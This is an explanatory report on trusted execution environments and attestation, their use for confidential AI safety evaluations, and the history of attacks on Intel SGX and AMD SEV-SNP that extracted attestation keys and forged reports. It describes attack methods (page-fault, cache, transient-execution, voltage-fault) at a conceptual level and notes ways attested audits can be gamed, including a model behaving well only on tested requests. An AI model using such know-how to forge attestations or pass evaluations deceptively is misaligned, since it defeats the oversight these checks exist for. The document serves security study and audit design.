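# Physical and side-channel attacks on CPU and GPU trusted execution environments

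## What does a trusted execution environment promise, and what does its attestation prove?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory and restricts other software's access to it. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation report, that identifies the code the area started with. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips with this feature. Cloud companies are the main buyers because their customers run programs on someone else's servers.

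The operator is whoever controls the server, its software and its premises. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator of an ordinary server can read all the data that a customer sends. It can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results. AMD's white paper on the technology (2020) adds that customers also want less exposure to bugs in the cloud provider's software.

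An outside evaluator who wants to test a developer's best AI models has to do it on hardware that the developer, or the developer's cloud provider, controls. This is because developers guard the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received such weights unencrypted so that a test could stay secret.

### Four products

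Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. With SGX, a programmer puts the sensitive part of an application into an enclave, a TEE that holds a single program. According to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022), enclaves on the original consumer chips had 128 MB of memory, and Intel's 2021 server version raised this to 512 GB.

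Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine instead. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a server runs many of them at once under a control program called the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is one that the hardware shields from the hypervisor. Ordinary software runs in it largely unchanged, and Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. However, the user must now trust an entire guest operating system rather than one small program.

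AMD added its protections in stages. SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory, and a 2017 extension also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers. SEV-SNP then added protection against a hypervisor that alters memory. AMD has built SEV-SNP into its server processors since 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*.

Large AI models need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, available on its H100 chip, extends a confidential VM to include a GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists a host processor with TDX or SEV-SNP among the mode's requirements. The protection of an AI workload therefore depends on both NVIDIA and the maker of the host processor.

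### What the hardware promises, and against whom

Confidentiality means nobody outside the TEE can read its data. Integrity means nobody outside can change the data unnoticed. Freshness means the TEE always reads the latest version written to memory.

Freshness is the least obvious of these, and encryption alone does not provide it. Suppose a program in a TEE keeps a running count of a model's wrong answers. An attacker copies the encrypted count while it is zero and puts the copy back at the end. This requires neither learning the key nor forging anything, because the TEE produced the old ciphertext itself and will decrypt it correctly to an out-of-date number. AMD calls this a replay attack and promises that under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine reading one of its private memory pages will get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

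How far these properties hold depends on the attacker. All four products are designed to protect against privileged software, including the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its device drivers and anything else that normally has more privileges than a customer's program. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats all of this software as malicious and possibly colluding. Earlier versions of SEV assumed that the hypervisor was benign but might have bugs.

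A side-channel attacker infers protected data from timing, memory access patterns, power use or visible ciphertext, without reading the data directly. According to the white paper, AMD leaves much of the defense against these attacks to the customer. Its hardware does not specifically prevent attacks through the processor's shared internal structures, such as caches, and AMD advises programmers to write sensitive code so that it doesn't leave revealing traces. That generation of hardware also offered no protection against an attacker who identifies the running program from its access patterns.

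An attacker with physical access can open the server and attach equipment to it. AMD claims to protect against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them offline. It treats attacks on the memory bus of a running machine as out of scope because, it says, they are "very complex" and need considerable local access and resources. Intel made a similar choice for servers. According to Ménétrey and colleagues, the consumer version of SGX protected memory against physical tampering and replay, but Intel dropped both protections in the 2021 server version to support far larger memory.

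One party can have all three of these capabilities. An operator who owns the building controls the hypervisor, can observe every side channel and has physical access to the servers. The operator can also use the hypervisor to stop a protected virtual machine at any time, or never run it, and no TEE is designed to prevent this.

### The attestation chain

A remote customer cannot see any of this protection, and a server without a TEE could claim to have one. Attestation lets the customer check such a claim. Anyone who uses the attestation report to make a decision, such as the customer, an auditor or a regulator, is called the relying party. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, distinguishes trust, which is a choice the relying party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Attestation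 provides evidence of trustworthiness, which can inform the relying party's choice.

The details vary by product, but the chain runs roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor, different for every chip. The chip derives a private key from them.
2. The chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. The key that signs the reports is the attestation key. SGX has an extra link here, which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes: an enclave supplied by Intel acts as a local certificate authority on the machine.
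3. When a TEE starts, the platform computes its measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same one.
4. The relying party sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The program in the TEE asks for an attestation report and hands over a short piece of data of its own choice, with the nonce in it. The platform adds the measurement and its own patch level, and signs the whole with the attestation key. On SGX a special "quoting enclave" does the signing, after it has checked that the request came from an enclave on the same chip. Intel calls the signed result a quote.
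6. The relying party checks the report.

We can write the report as (*m*, *v*, *d*), where *m* is the measurement, *v* the patch level and *d* free data. The relying party accepts it if the signature traces back through the certificates to the chip maker, *v* is at least some minimum, *m* equals the expected measurement, and *d* contains the nonce the relying party sent. Each condition rules out a different trick. For example, the signature check rules out a machine imitating a TEE, and the nonce check rules out the replay of an old report.

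An attestation includes the patch level because TEEs have flaws, which chip makers repair by updating firmware and microcode, the low-level code that runs the chip. After a repair, the chip maker marks unpatched platforms as out of date. This process is called TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Trask and colleagues explain that the signing key depends on the versions of the low-level code, so an operator cannot claim patches it has not installed.

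The relying party has to establish which program the expected measurement stands for, because a hash identifies a program without describing it. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the relying party can build the program and compute the measurement itself, or leave this to someone it trusts. If the code is secret, the relying party has to trust what the publisher says about it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, remarks that such a relying party knows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

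A machine with a GPU has a second chip that must be attested. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead component collects it for an outside verifier. The relying party has to examine the GPU's report along with the processor's.

The whole chain depends on keeping the attestation key secret. Someone who obtained a key that the chip maker still recognises could use a computer with no TEE to sign a report with any measurement, patch level and free data, and the report would pass every check above. Leaking this key is worse than leaking a customer's data, which breaks only confidentiality, because the relying party can no longer trust anything signed with the key.

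### An evaluation inside a confidential VM

Suppose a developer wants to convince a regulator that its new model refuses dangerous requests. It starts a confidential VM with a GPU attached. The VM contains a small public program, which loads the model's weights *W*, the evaluation code *C* and the test set *T*, computes a hash of each, runs the test and arrives at a score *s*. It then asks for an attestation report with this in the free data field:

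*d* = *H*(*H*(*W*), *H*(*C*), *H*(*T*), *s*, *n*)

where *H* is the hash function and *n* the regulator's nonce. The developer sends the regulator the report, the three inner hashes and the score. The regulator hashes them together with its nonce and compares the outcome with *d*. If the values match and the report passes the usual checks, the regulator holds an attested safety result, without ever having seen the weights.

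The platform's measurement is a hash of the public program, taken at the start. The weights arrive later, so the program hashes them. The regulator believes the hash of the weights because it has read the program and knows from the measurement that this program was running.

If the hardware has not been compromised, a valid report shows that a genuine chip at an accepted patch level started exactly the published program, and that this program wrote *d*. Since the program writes *d* only after the test has finished, *s* is the score that the code *C* gave the weights *W* on the test *T*. The developer cannot raise the score afterwards, substitute a different model under the same hash or drop the hard questions. This assumes that the published program has no bug that lets the evaluation code or the model interfere with it. Imamura says the relying party must trust the correctness of the measured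 software as well as the chip.

Imamura's own design is nearly the same and puts a digest of the audited file, the audit's settings and its verdict in the free data field. The file could be a model's weights and the verdict a benchmark score, but the prototype only ran a security checker on Python code inside an SGX enclave. He thinks the certificate needs no nonce because it records a finished computation, not the current state of a server. It remains valid until a TCB recovery covers the platform that issued it, after which someone has to rerun the audit on a patched machine.

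### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working system of this kind at the University of Cambridge. The TEE starts from a public image, generates a fresh key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the public key. The model's owner and the auditor each check that report, then use the key to encrypt the weights and the test respectively, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a report in a public log that ties the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data to the result.

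Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, not on any of the four products described above. Nitro Enclaves offer attestation in the same way, but Imamura does not count them as TEEs proper because their isolation relies on Amazon's hypervisor. The enclaves also had no GPU, so the researchers used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave, once on the same number of processor cores and once on a machine of the same price. They also ran an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU.

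| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores (same price) | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The summary of these figures puts the system's cost at 2.2 times that of a plain processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second ratio does not match the table, where the enclave costs $5.80 and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure compares an unprotected processor, at $2.61, with the GPU.

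Very little of that overhead comes from the protection itself. On equal cores the enclave was only a tenth slower, and its cost doubled because Nitro required a larger machine. The rest comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version on GPUs with confidential computing might reduce the overhead to a factor of five, which now looks pessimistic. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on an H100 in confidential mode, and 5.5 to 10.7 per cent for TDX on a single processor. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured 45 to 70 per cent more throughput with the protection off, but they repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU, and loading encrypted weights is the slow part. An evaluation that loads one model and then queries it for hours should have a loss closer to the low figures.

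Trask and colleagues have since done it with a commercial model, running Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TDX virtual machine with an H100. They tested it on prompts that no model had processed before, drawn from the reserve of a safety benchmark called AILuminate. An earlier pilot in 2024, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, had tried the idea on GPT-2, which was then five years old, with five rows of test data.

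### What a valid report leaves open

Even on perfect hardware, an attested safety result covers only one run. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the good ones, so a verdict does not mean that "no audit ever failed". The three processor columns in the table come from the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between them to random sampling of the model's answers. Yet accuracy on MMLU ranges from 48.6 to 52.6 per cent. A developer who got these results from three runs and published only the best would report a score four points above the worst without changing the model. The operator's power to halt a virtual machine makes this easier, because the operator can stop a run that is going badly. A nonce does not help much, because it shows that a report is recent, and the developer can use the same nonce in several runs.

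Cryptography also cannot show whether the test was a good one, and a high score is evidence of safety only to the extent that it was. A test set of ten easy questions produces just as valid a report as a demanding one. Imamura takes the quality of the audit tools as given and leaves the relying party to decide what a verdict is worth. The hash of the weights does not show how the model was trained, so a developer who had the test questions beforehand could have trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Keeping the test secret from the developer, as their system and Attestable Audits both do, addresses that problem, but a model could still behave well on the test and badly on a request the test left out.

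An attested audit does not by itself prove that the public gets the audited model, because the developer could deploy a different one. *Attestable Audits* adds a separate step for this, in which a second TEE loads weights only if their hash matches the audited one and attaches a fresh report to every answer. *KNOX* (2026) likewise binds each output to a hash of the weights that produced it. *Attestable Audits* also lets a developer prove that the small audited model is a compressed copy of the large one it sells, and treats the audit as a valid approximation for the large model. This proof cannot show that the two models behave alike. In the paper's own table, the compressed model scores more than seven points lower on MMLU, although the larger context of the GPU version accounts for part of that.

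The last condition is that the hardware holds. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and operated the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators, an institute called AVERI, knew and accepted that some of Google's code for running the model was closed to inspection. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. They write that, in general, a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break a TEE's guarantees. That is true only if the provider cannot extract the chip's secrets, or change what the TEE reads from memory, without the chip maker's help.

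## How was Intel SGX broken between 2015 and 2023?

Researchers found new ways to break SGX almost every year from its launch in 2015 until 2023. Most attacks needed only control of the operating system. Every operator has that control, and Intel designed SGX to withstand it. In the early attacks, researchers inferred an enclave's secrets from its behaviour. From 2018 on, they could read an enclave's memory directly, and in several cases they extracted the attestation key, which lets its holder forge attestation reports.

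### Watching which memory an enclave uses

SGX encrypts an enclave's memory but lets the operating system control where that memory is stored. The operating system manages memory in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages and can mark any page as unavailable. When a program tries to use an unavailable page, the processor triggers a page fault, which stops the program and hands control to the operating system. The operating system normally fetches the page and lets the program continue.

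*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how a malicious operating system can use page faults to spy on a program. The operating system blocks access to selected pages, notes which one the program tries to use, unblocks that page and lets the program continue. Repeating this produces a list of pages in the order the program used them. To interpret the list, the attacker uses a copy of the program to work out beforehand what each page contains.

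The paper's example is a program that greets men with one function and women with another. The main program is on page 1, the function for men on page 2 and the function for women on page 3. Three people log in, and the operating system records the page sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 3. This sequence reveals that a man logged in first, followed by two women, even though the operating system has not decrypted anything.

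In real programs many functions share a page, and under SGX the operating system can see only which page caused a fault, not the position within it. Xu and colleagues distinguished functions on the same page by the pages accessed before them. Suppose two functions are both on page 5, but the program always reaches the first from page 8 and the second from page 9. The sequence 8, 5 then identifies the first function, and 9, 5 identifies the second. In their attacks, sequences of two or three pages were usually enough.

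Page-fault attacks on Haven and InkTag, two systems for running ordinary applications on an untrusted operating system, recovered complete text documents from a spell checker and a font-rendering library, and the outlines of pictures from a JPEG decompression library. Each attack needed only a single run because the page-fault channel has no noise. Earlier side-channel attacks had to average many noisy measurements, which mostly limited them to cryptographic keys that a program uses repeatedly. The page-fault channel also applies to SGX because, as *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) explains, SGX gives the operating system full control of an enclave's page table, the record of where each page is.

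In 2017, several groups published finer-grained attacks that used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in lines of 64 bytes, each 64 times smaller than a page. The attacker fills part of the cache with data, lets the enclave run, and then times reading that data back. A slow read means that the enclave has pushed the attacker's data out, which shows roughly which addresses the enclave used. The survey *SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers have used such access patterns to recover keys for AES, the standard encryption cipher, when the software used lookup tables. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hähnel, Cui and Peinado, 2017) added two more channels. Later attacks interrupted enclaves often enough to follow them one instruction at a time, and one of these, CopyCat, recovers a signing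 key from a single run.

Intel did not treat most of these attacks as flaws in SGX. *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice Security And Crypto Review* (2016) lists cache-timing attacks among the limitations Intel had documented. *SGAxe* (Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020) quotes Intel as writing that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer".

The developer's main remedy is constant-time code, in which neither the memory accesses nor the order of instructions depends on a secret. The greeting program could call both functions for every user and discard the message it doesn't need. The operating system would then record 1, 2, 1, 3 for everyone. Many programmers have written ciphers this way, but doing it for a whole application is much harder, and van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found that the general-purpose tools were either too slow or covered too little. Intel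 later added AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave respond when it is interrupted and so makes some defences easier to build.

### Reading an enclave's memory directly

Intel's position assumes that a careful programmer can keep secrets from leaking. In 2018 researchers began to publish attacks for which this was false.

These attacks exploit the way a processor saves time by executing instructions before earlier ones have finished. If the processor guessed wrongly, or an instruction had no permission to read some data, it discards the results. This discarded work, called transient execution, still leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret byte during transient execution and load one of 256 memory locations depending on the byte's value. The attacker then times access to all 256 locations, and the one that responds quickly reveals the value.

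*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018), the first version of Spectre for SGX, trained the processor to guess wrongly inside an enclave, so that it briefly ran a fragment of the enclave's own code that exposed secret data. The attack depended on such fragments, which a developer could in principle find and remove. Intel released microcode that stopped outsiders from influencing the guesses, and its attestation service began to return an error for reports from unpatched chips. These measures could not protect secrets that relying parties had already sent to those chips. An attacker could also still extract an attestation key from an unpatched chip and sign reports with it. The signature would be valid but outdated, so the fix worked only for relying parties that rejected outdated platforms.

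*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that reads any enclave data in the L1 cache, the cache closest to the processor core, where data is unencrypted. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the enclave's code. It works even when the enclave isn't running, because the operating system can load the enclave's data into the cache. SGX lets the operating system move an enclave's pages out of memory when memory runs short and bring them back later, and the processor decrypts each page as it returns.

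Foreshadow read the memory of Intel's quoting enclave, which signs SGX's reports, and extracted its attestation key. It used the key to sign counterfeit quotes, which led a remote party to accept an ordinary program under the attacker's control as a genuine enclave. It also extracted sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt data they store on disk. An attacker with a sealing key can change the stored data and re-encrypt it, and the enclave cannot detect the change. Victims are unlikely to notice the attack, because it leaves no trace in typical logs and an attacker who controls the operating system can edit the logs anyway.

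Two teams found the flaw independently and reported it to Intel on 3 and 23 January 2018, seven months before it became public in August. Intel's microcode update clears the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. Owners also had to turn off Hyper-Threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, because a program on the same core could otherwise read the cache while the enclave was still running.

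In 2019 researchers showed that enclave data also lingers in small buffers inside the processor. Intel responded with updates that overwrite these buffers when the processor switches between programs. The CacheOut attack got around this by pushing data out of the cache and into a buffer that had already been overwritten.

In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues used CacheOut to extract an attestation key from a machine with every available patch. Its chip had built-in protection against Foreshadow, and Intel's attestation service reported the machine as trusted. The attack needed a processor feature that operating systems had disabled on such machines as a precaution. The researchers re-enabled it, which SGX's threat model allows because it assumes the attacker controls the operating system.

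Researchers ran Intel's quoting enclave and used page faults, the technique from 2015, to pause it while its sealing key was in memory. One of Intel's recent security measures made this easier by sending every returning function through the same piece of code, which gave the researchers a convenient place to pause the enclave. With the enclave paused, they read the key in its expanded form, a sequence of 176 bytes that AES computes from the original. On average they read 148.6 of these bytes correctly, or 84 per cent. AES expands its keys by a fixed rule in which each byte follows from two others, so the researchers could find and correct the errors in seconds on a laptop. They then used the sealing key to decrypt the attestation key, which the operating system stores on disk in encrypted form.

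The researchers told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019 and published their first results on SGX on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June, which left fully updated machines publicly known to be vulnerable and without a patch for more than four months.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are responsible for side channels. Intel itself had written the quoting enclave and hardened it against the latest attacks. Constant-time code would not have helped, because the enclave was not executing when the key leaked. Intel did accept responsibility for fixing attacks that read enclave memory, and its statement makes sense if it covers only access patterns. But in practice attackers can combine the two kinds of attack. Without page faults, which Intel had left to developers, the researchers could not have frozen the enclave at the right moment. Van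 Schaik, Seto and colleagues wrote in the 2022 preprint of their survey that developers cannot prevent this use of page faults and that Intel's updates did not either.

Downfall, published in 2023, reads data from the processor's vector registers. These registers hold data for instructions that work on many values at once, including those that perform AES encryption, so the attack can expose keys. The survey lists all eight chip generations it covers, from 2015 to 2021, as affected. Intel patched seven of them in the third quarter of 2023 but never patched the 2015 generation, which it had already stopped supporting.

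### Why a leaked key harms people who never used that machine

Intel designed SGX's original attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to let a chip prove that it was genuine without revealing which chip it was. Each chip has its own private key, but a single public key verifies the signatures of a whole group. According to van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, a group contains millions of chips.

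Suppose each chip in a group has its own private key, but the whole group shares one public key. A relying party checks signatures against the public key, and a signature made with any of the private keys passes. If an attacker extracts one chip's private key, the relying party can no longer be sure of a report from any chip in the group, because the attacker could have signed it. This is true even if the relying party has never dealt with the compromised chip.

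EPID has a second mode in which a relying party can tell whether two reports came from the same chip. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues note that Intel recommends this mode by default, and that it would let a relying party notice that a forged report came from an unfamiliar machine. This only helps a relying party that already knows which machine to expect. A service that accepts any genuine chip has nothing to compare a new report with. Giving every chip a separate public key would not solve this problem, because the stolen key would still belong to a genuine chip.

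Intel can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft, which a thief has good reason to hide. Revocation also becomes impractical on a large scale, because each revoked platform adds to the work every other machine in the group must do to attest. The 2022 preprint calculates that if someone published the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group, each attestation in that group would take about an hour. It estimates that an attacker could do this for $36 million.

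### Causing errors by changing the voltage

A processor makes mistakes if its voltage is too low for its clock speed. Intel's chips let privileged software adjust the voltage, and in 2019 two research groups used this against SGX in attacks called Plundervolt and V0LTpwn. According to van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, Plundervolt caused errors in the instructions that an enclave uses to encrypt data with AES, to obtain its keys and to produce the report it passes to the quoting enclave. An attacker can work out the AES key by comparing faulty encrypted output with correct output.

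Memory encryption does not prevent errors caused by changing the processor's voltage, because they happen inside the processor, where the data is unencrypted. Attestation doesn't detect them either, because a program with the right measurement can still produce a wrong answer if the processor miscalculates. Intel fixed this with microcode that disables the voltage controls, and a machine cannot get fully trusted status while they are active.

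Two years later, VoltPillager achieved a similar effect with hardware. The processor sends signals to a separate chip on the circuit board, the voltage regulator, to set how much power it supplies, and VoltPillager interferes with that connection. Disabling the software controls does not prevent the attack. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues record no fix and class it as outside SGX's threat model. A fully patched machine with the best possible attestation result is therefore still open to this attack by anyone with physical access to it.

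Developers can make fault attacks harder by running an important calculation more than once and comparing the results, since an attacker is unlikely to cause the same error twice. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues call this promising but say that a full defence against faults is still a research problem.

Power use can also leak secrets without any tampering. PLATYPUS, a 2020 attack, read the processor's built-in energy meter from software and recovered AES keys from the readings. Intel restricted access to the meter. In 2022, researchers found that changes in the processor's speed reveal similar information, and the survey lists no patch for this leak.

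### A processor that returned the data itself

ÆPIC Leak, published in 2022, exploits a flaw in how some chips handle reads from the APIC, the interrupt controller that signals each processor core when a device needs attention. Software that read the controller's registers in an unusual way received leftover data from an internal buffer, which could include data from an enclave. Because the read itself returned the data, the attack needed neither timing measurements nor transient execution.

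The flaw affected Ice Lake and Rocket Lake, the two newest generations in the survey. Neither had been vulnerable to Foreshadow, CacheOut or the buffer attacks of 2019, so people who had bought the latest chips for their security were now worse off than owners of older ones. The attack recovers three quarters of every second cache line, or three eighths of an enclave's memory. That is enough to reconstruct an AES key, because the key's expanded form is highly redundant.

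The table gives the survey's classification of the main attacks by who has to stop them.

| Attack | Published | What the attacker gets | Who has to act | Intel's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled-channel attacks | 2015 | The 4 KB pages an enclave uses | Enclave developer | None |
| Cache attacks | 2017 | The 64-byte cache lines an enclave uses | Enclave developer | None |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Enclave memory and registers | Intel | Q2 2018 |
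| Plundervolt | 2019 | AES keys, through faulty calculations | Intel | Q4 2019 |
| CacheOut, used in SGAxe | 2020 | Enclave memory and registers | Intel | Q2 2020 |
| VoltPillager | 2021 | AES keys, through faulty calculations | Intel | None (outside the threat model) |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Part of enclave memory, registers | Intel | Q4 2022 |
| Downfall | 2023 | Vector registers | Intel | Q3 2023, except for 2015 chips |

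In six of the eight rows, an enclave's author can do little except refuse to run it on machines that Intel has not yet patched. A relying party that reviews an enclave's source code and finds no faults has therefore checked only part of what it depends on.

### How long a broken machine keeps passing

Both steps of a TCB recovery, delivering the patch and marking unpatched machines as out of date, have been slow with SGX.

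The patch is slow to arrive because of how the original scheme creates keys. The processor derives them at startup, using the patch level it has then. The operating system loads later, so a patch that it installs cannot raise the patch level in the attestation report. The patch therefore has to be in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, which comes from the manufacturer of the computer or its motherboard. Manufacturers test BIOS updates carefully because a bad one can damage the machine, and owners usually have to install them by hand.

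Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured the delay by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. Of about 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 were the first to fix one of six serious SGX flaws on a particular product. Half of HP's products had the patch within 25 days of a flaw becoming public, while Lenovo took 125 days to reach the same share. The median manufacturer took 52 days. These figures are optimistic because they exclude products that never received a patch and don't account for whether owners installed it. For comparison, the survey cites a study of software security flaws in which 78.8 per cent had a fix by the day of disclosure. Intel's newer attestation scheme, DCAP, lets the operating system install the patch and raise the patch level itself, so it can avoid the wait for a BIOS update.

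Intel also waits before it marks unpatched machines as out of date, presumably to give manufacturers time. ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws show how long this can take:

- On 9 August 2022 the flaws were public, according to the survey. Intel planned to complete the TCB recovery by 7 March 2023.
- In October 2022, two months after disclosure, Intel's attestation service was still reporting vulnerable machines as trusted.
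- After van Schaik, Seto and colleagues told Intel what they had been able to do in the meantime, it moved the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms.
- Some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023.

Even on the faster schedule, vulnerable machines passed attestation for 112 days after the flaw became public; under the original plan, it would have been 210 days. During those 112 days, an attacker could buy an affected machine, extract its attestation key, and use the key to forge reports that Intel's service would confirm as coming from a trusted platform.

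After the recovery, reports signed with the stolen key show an outdated patch level. A relying party that accepted a forgery in October would learn this only if it rechecked the old report. Imamura's rule that audits must be rerun after a TCB recovery covers this case if someone applies it to every result from the affected chips.

### What happened to two products

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues also extracted the most important secrets from two commercial products that relied on SGX. Only one of the products required machines with trusted status.

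The Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many independent computers, that is meant to keep its users' transactions private. In October 2022 its currency had a market value of about $150 million. Every participating computer must run an SGX enclave, and all the enclaves hold the same 32-byte secret, called the consensus seed. The keys that protect the network's data all derive from this seed. Proposing new entries in the ledger required a deposit of at least $35,100, but any machine that passed attestation could join as an ordinary member and receive the seed.

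The network's users believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the original paper had not demonstrated the attack on the type of server that the network's documentation required. The researchers bought a server with a Rocket Lake chip, which met the requirement but was vulnerable. Intel's service reported it as trusted, so the network enrolled it and sent it the seed. The researchers then used page faults to freeze the enclave while it was decrypting the stored seed, recovered the sealing key with ÆPIC Leak, and decrypted the seed themselves. They extracted the machine's attestation key by a similar method.

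The seed had not changed since the network introduced private transactions in September 2020, so anyone who had it could read all users' balances and payments from that date on. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions. After they reported the problem, the network blocked vulnerable chips and later moved to a new seed, but anyone who copied the old seed can still read the old transactions. The network did not rely on SGX to keep the ledger correct, so the attack could not be used to steal funds or create money. WireTap, a later attack on the memory bus, also obtained the network's master key.

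PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used SGX to hide the disc decryption keys from the computer's owner. PowerDVD's publisher, CyberLink, accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date. The researchers could therefore use the four-year-old Foreshadow attack to take an attestation key from an unpatched computer. They wrote a short program that imitated a genuine enclave by signing reports with this key, and CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys. They then used the disc keys to play an unmodified disc in a different program, on a computer without SGX support.

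CyberLink had a commercial reason for its leniency. Its customers wanted to watch films, and many would not know how to update a BIOS. Intel has also deprecated SGX on consumer chips, so they could not solve the problem by buying a new computer. The preprint predicted that PowerDVD would keep accepting outdated machines, and suggested that CyberLink give small groups of customers different keys so that it could at least revoke any that leaked.

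An auditor who deals with a few servers in a data centre is better placed than CyberLink, because it can insist on the latest patches without losing customers. The Secret Network's experience is more worrying for such an auditor, because a strict patch policy would still have admitted the researchers' server. Intel's service reported that server as fully up to date on the day it joined.

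## How have confidential virtual machines been broken without touching the memory bus?

A confidential VM runs a whole operating system, whose programmers mostly assumed they could trust the underlying hardware. But the hypervisor still presents that hardware to the VM. It also decides when the VM runs, delivers its interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle something else) and configures much of the chip. Intel and AMD have added firmware to stop the hypervisor from abusing these powers, and the relying party has to trust that firmware too.

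Researchers have attacked both the running virtual machine and the added firmware, mostly on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX may have fewer known failures partly because Intel discloses less about how it works. For *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) set out to examine how both companies check a server's configuration, but they dropped Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published part of its firmware's source code.

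### The firmware that keeps the hypervisor out

AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small, separate processor on the same chip as the main cores, creates and destroys confidential VMs and signs their attestation reports. It starts before the main cores do and is meant to run only firmware that AMD has signed.

AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as hostile. This is sensible for a cloud because large providers often use their own motherboards and so control the BIOS, as Schlüter and colleagues note.

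In the versions of AMD SEV before SEV-SNP, encrypting memory was not enough to protect a virtual machine, because the hypervisor could change which physical page of memory stood behind each page that the virtual machine used. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a program that has a password check on one page and an unrelated function that always returns zero on another. The program treats a zero from the password check as meaning that the password was right. The hypervisor cannot read either page or write anything meaningful to it, but it can swap the two. The program then calls the unrelated function instead of the password check and accepts any password.

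SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table (RMP). For every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, the table records which virtual machine owns the page and the address where it belongs in that machine's memory. The processor checks the table when software accesses memory, and blocks the access if the hypervisor has swapped the page or is trying to write to one that belongs to a virtual machine.

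Each entry takes 16 bytes. A server with 4 tebibytes of memory has about a billion pages, so its table takes up 16 gibibytes, far more than fits on the chip. AMD therefore keeps the table in ordinary memory and includes entries for the pages the table itself occupies, which block the hypervisor from writing to those pages. This protection works only once those entries exist, so something else has to guard the table while the PSP fills it in.

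The PSP also keeps a guest context page for each virtual machine. This page holds the machine's measurement and its policy, which includes whether the operator may debug it. In debug mode the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt or write to any part of the virtual machine's memory, so a careful customer checks in the attestation report that debugging is off. The PSP encrypts the context page, but Schlüter and colleagues found that only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. An attacker who corrupts the RMP can therefore change the PSP's record of a virtual machine.

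The TDX module, which is software signed by Intel, runs on the main cores in a special mode rather than on a separate security processor. It stands between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. Other Intel code checks that the BIOS has configured the machine correctly. Schlüter and colleagues cite a review by Google's Project Zero, which looked for ways a hostile BIOS could defeat TDX and found none, but complained of lacking specifications and source code.

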